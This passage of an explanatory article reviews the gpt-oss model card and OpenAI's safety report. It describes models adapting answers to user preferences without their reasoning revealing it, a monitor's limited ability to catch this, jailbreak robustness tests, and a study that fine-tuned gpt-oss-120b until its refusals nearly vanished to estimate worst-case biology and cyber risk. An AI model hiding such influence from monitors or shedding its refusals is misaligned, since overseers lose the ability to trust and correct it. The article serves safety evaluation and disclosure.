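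The same study also measured how much the reasoning helps a monitor check the model. GPT-5.6-Luna, another OpenAI model, read transcripts from the largest model in each of eight families, including gpt-oss-120b, and scored how far the answer had been adapted to the user. The study reported AUROC, the probability that a transcript with an adapted answer scores higher than one without, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With the reasoning included, the monitor reached only 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added 0.010 to 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more, 0.020 to 0.027, in all conditions.

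Some researchers think tests of this kind are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never names the hint. In one of its examples, a model is asked whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Before seeing a professor's hint, the model reasoned that the coin would meet too much resistance and answered no. Afterwards, it reasoned that mercury has very low resistance and answered yes. The new reasoning never mentions the professor, but it does lead to the new answer.

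This objection is fair if the aim is to describe how the model got from its argument to its answer. It is a weaker defense of the card's promise of trust, because a user would also want to know that the argument changed when a professor suggested a different answer. Developers can use gpt-oss's reasoning to find problems, and they should take seriously any improper influence that appears in it, but they can't assume there was no such influence just because none appears.

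## What does OpenAI's separate report add about fine-tuning and safety?

Most of what OpenAI has published about the risks of gpt-oss is in a separate report, which each card links to near the top. The link was originally labeled "system card". OpenAI says in the report's introduction that it calls the document a "model card" instead because other people will build and maintain the systems that use gpt-oss, and will make their own decisions about keeping them safe.

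OpenAI's hosted products have protections outside the model as well as in it, but people who download gpt-oss get only the model. OpenAI writes that some developers will have to add their own safeguards to match what its products provide, advice that the card doesn't include.

### Card and report against the original template

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a "short (one to two page)" record with every trained model. They were worried about systems such as commercial face detectors, whose failures on darker-skinned women came to light only after people had started using them. Their template has nine headings:

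| Heading | Hugging Face card | OpenAI report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, sizes, licence, citation; no knowledge cutoff | Architecture, training hours, knowledge cutoff |
| Intended use | One line for each size; no out-of-scope uses | Agentic work; not for diagnosing or treating disease |
| Factors that affect performance | Reasoning effort, without results | Reasoning effort, tools, language |
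| Metrics | None | Accuracy, hallucination rate, share of safe responses |
| Evaluation data | None | Named benchmarks, many with descriptions |
| Training data | None | A few sentences |
| Quantitative analyses | None in the text | Scores by effort level and language; two bias scores |
| Ethical considerations | None | Misuse risks, safety training, outside review |
| Caveats and recommendations | Use harmony; keep the reasoning from end users | Add safeguards; filter the reasoning before showing it |

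The report gives the least detail on results for different groups of people, which Mitchell and colleagues cared about most. OpenAI ran BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes, but gives only two overall scores per model. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, the 120b responded correctly 87% of the time, the 20b 79% and o4-mini 82%. When a question did contain enough information, the scores were 90%, 89% and 95%. OpenAI calls this "about parity", although the 120b made twice as many mistakes as o4-mini on the answerable questions.

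Language is the only user characteristic for which OpenAI gives a full breakdown. On a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages, the 120b at high effort scored 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba, while the 20b scored 81.2% and 50.1%. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI's launch post, describes the training text as mostly English, which probably explains the gap. The Hugging Face cards include none of this information, which would matter to a developer planning a service in Yoruba.

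### Is a short card enough?

OpenAI wrote a fuller card for a simpler model in 2019, the *GPT-2 model card*. It credited Mitchell and colleagues as the inspiration and gave the date when the training data ended. OpenAI wrote at the time that the card would "give people a sense of the issues inherent to language models". In the card, the company said it did not support uses that "require the generated text to be true", and it advised against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer had first studied the relevant biases. Hugging Face quotes both warnings on its own GPT-2 page, under a heading about misuse.

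The shorter gpt-oss card is still defensible. At about 7 kilobytes, it is close to the length Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and their template includes a link to a paper for more detail. They also wrote that developers could adapt the headings to the model. Someone who opens a repository to install a model mainly needs the commands. Keeping the test results in one document also saves OpenAI from maintaining them in two nearly identical cards.

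The case against it is stronger, because a few lines would cover the most important omissions. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposed standard for open releases, recommends that a model card cover risks and mitigations as well as intended uses. The gpt-oss card lists five ways to run the models but doesn't mention that they often get facts wrong. Readers could also easily assume that the link called "Model card" leads back to the same text, because Hugging Face calls the page itself the model card.

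NVIDIA's page for the 20b includes safety figures copied from OpenAI's results on its standard refusal test. OpenAI says in the report that its recent models score so high on this test that it no longer gives a useful signal. Results from a harder test in the same report would have given developers more information.

### How safely do the unmodified models behave?

That harder test, Production Benchmarks, uses longer conversations that resemble real use. Other language models grade the responses, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's content policies. The 120b beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories, tied on extremism and did worse on violent wrongdoing (0.817 against 0.845). The 20b beat o4-mini in seven.

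These results are good relative to o4-mini's, but the absolute scores show that developers still have plenty of work to do. In the non-violent wrongdoing category, the 120b scored 0.692 and the 20b scored 0.656, so about a third of their responses were unsafe by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that the models should refuse. Depending on the category, the 120b responded safely in 97.9% to 99.3% of cases, the 20b in 96.0% to 98.2% and o4-mini in 97.4% to 99.1%. The test covers only published techniques, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle new ones. OpenAI also offered a $500,000 prize fund for outsiders who found new safety problems in the models.

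Factual accuracy is a bigger problem. OpenAI tested it with SimpleQA, about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, questions about people. The models could not browse the web. OpenAI counted correct answers as accuracy and wrong answers as hallucinations, so whatever remains should be questions that the model declined to answer:

| Test | Result | 120b | 20b | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
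| SimpleQA | Correct | 0.168 | 0.067 | 0.234 |
| SimpleQA | Wrong (hallucination rate) | 0.782 | 0.914 | 0.750 |
| SimpleQA | Remainder | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| PersonQA | Correct | 0.298 | 0.155 | 0.356 |
| PersonQA | Wrong (hallucination rate) | 0.491 | 0.532 | 0.361 |
| PersonQA | Remainder | 0.211 | 0.313 | 0.283 |

On SimpleQA, the 20b answered 91% of the questions incorrectly and declined only about 2%. The questions are hard, since o4-mini also got three quarters of them wrong, so the error rate in everyday use should be lower. The low rate of declining is still worrying, because it means the model usually guesses when it doesn't know.

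OpenAI says it expected this result because smaller models store less knowledge. It adds that letting a model look things up tends to reduce the errors. Developers who want reliable facts from the 20b should therefore connect it to a search tool or to their own documents. GPT-2's card warned about the same weakness.

### What does "fine-tunable" mean in practice?

OpenAI states in the card that the 20b can be fine-tuned on consumer hardware and the 120b on a single H100 node, but it does not specify the fine-tuning method, which determines whether that hardware is sufficient.

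Ordinary training that updates every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and running averages of past gradients. For the 120b, this is 116.83 billion × 16 bytes, or about 1,870 GB, while eight H100 chips have 640 GB in total. The 20b would need about 335 GB, roughly ten times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card.

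The card's hardware claims make sense for lighter methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. An H100 node can hold the 120b even at 16 bits per weight, which takes 234 GB. The 20b takes 42 GB at 16 bits, too much for most consumer cards, so its frozen weights would have to stay in a compressed format such as MXFP4. These lighter methods are enough for many jobs, such as teaching a model a company's terminology or style. Retraining every weight usually takes more hardware than the card suggests.

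Some organizations were fine-tuning the models before the public release. OpenAI names AI Sweden, Orange and Snowflake as early partners. Their projects ranged from running the models on their own premises for data security to fine-tuning them on specialized data.

The most important thing missing from the card is that people with bad intentions can fine-tune the models too. In the report, OpenAI warns that "determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass safety refusals" or train them directly for harm. OpenAI could respond to misuse of a hosted model by adding protections or closing an account, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

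In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave the 120b further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, but it kept its general abilities. The safety scores above therefore describe the model OpenAI released, and a modified copy may behave very differently.

### How dangerous could an attacker make the 120b?

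Wallace and colleagues argued that a serious attacker would modify an open model before using it. Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated misuse by measuring how often the released version refused, which they said misses this threat. To simulate such an attacker, they trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release either version.

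OpenAI's report assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The test is demanding because few criminals have such resources and the researchers also used OpenAI's own training methods.

The researchers wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for rating dangerous abilities. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, to create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below High, so the researchers used o3 as their main comparison. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but they left that out because the model was far from High and they thought extra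 training was unlikely to get it there.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but finding mistakes in laboratory procedures remained difficult for it. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about errors in published procedures, every model scored below the 54% expert baseline. On TroubleshootingBench, a new test based on procedures that are not available online, every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve scientists with doctorates.

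OpenAI says that the fine-tuned model did worse than o3 overall, which is true of most of OpenAI's own biology tests. But on four automated tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The specialized version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges, and its improvement over the original model was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them, and that many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that training on hacking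 did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the 120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss or close to it. The comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's capability relative to the other open models, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools.

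Besides filtering the pretraining data, OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets as a precaution. This seems to have had little effect on what the model could do, since gpt-oss performed about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction.

### What did the outside reviewers change?

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and suggested outside audits to complement it. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the method of its adversarial study. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on laboratory errors and reported more clearly when a model had failed a test because it refused.

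METR made 17 of the recommendations. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight and partly addressed a ninth, which was to publish clear criteria for High. In the report, OpenAI lists "clarified the preparedness criteria" among the completed items. METR (2025) disagreed because OpenAI had not said which expert scores a model would have to beat. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them.

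This is a serious gap because the argument depends on where the threshold for High is. Before the study, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on every one of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a lot could depend on that one test. Its baseline is also unclear, since OpenAI calls the 54% a consensus score in the report, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile. Outsiders can check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't check how far either model is from High.

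The review was also narrower than "reviewed by independent experts" might suggest. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. At the start, the reviewers received an early draft and test transcripts based on o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it removed one comparison with the confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

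### How far do the results reach?

OpenAI did the adversarial training only on the 120b, because it is the more capable of the two models. If the 120b stays below High, the 20b probably does too. However, the 20b is the one people can fine-tune at home, and nobody has published an equivalent study of what that fine-tuning could produce.

Wallace and colleagues list other reasons why they may have underestimated the risk. Their training data was small and left out some skills, their tools were basic, and they did not try further pretraining, which might add knowledge the model lacks. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so scores measure only how well a model handles steps an attacker would need. METR points out that the study does not cover a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes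 the new weights.

The comparison with other open models dates from August 2025, when the rivals were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Two of them came out while OpenAI was still testing. By September 2026, Mozilla put open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. K3, from Kimi K2's developer Moonshot, scored 88.3 on a test of working in a computer terminal, while OpenAI's closed model Sol scored 88.8.

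o3 dates from April 2025, so with a four-month lag, open models had probably passed its general level long before late 2026. An attacker choosing an open model at that point would have little reason to start with gpt-oss, which makes it easier to defend OpenAI's claim that the release adds little to what is already available. OpenAI's claim that nobody could fine-tune the 120b to reach High is now less certain, because the weights are still available and an attacker can use better training methods and learn from stronger models.

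Wallace and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that a series of open releases could reach High through small steps that each look harmless compared with the one before. They urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then need new techniques, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.
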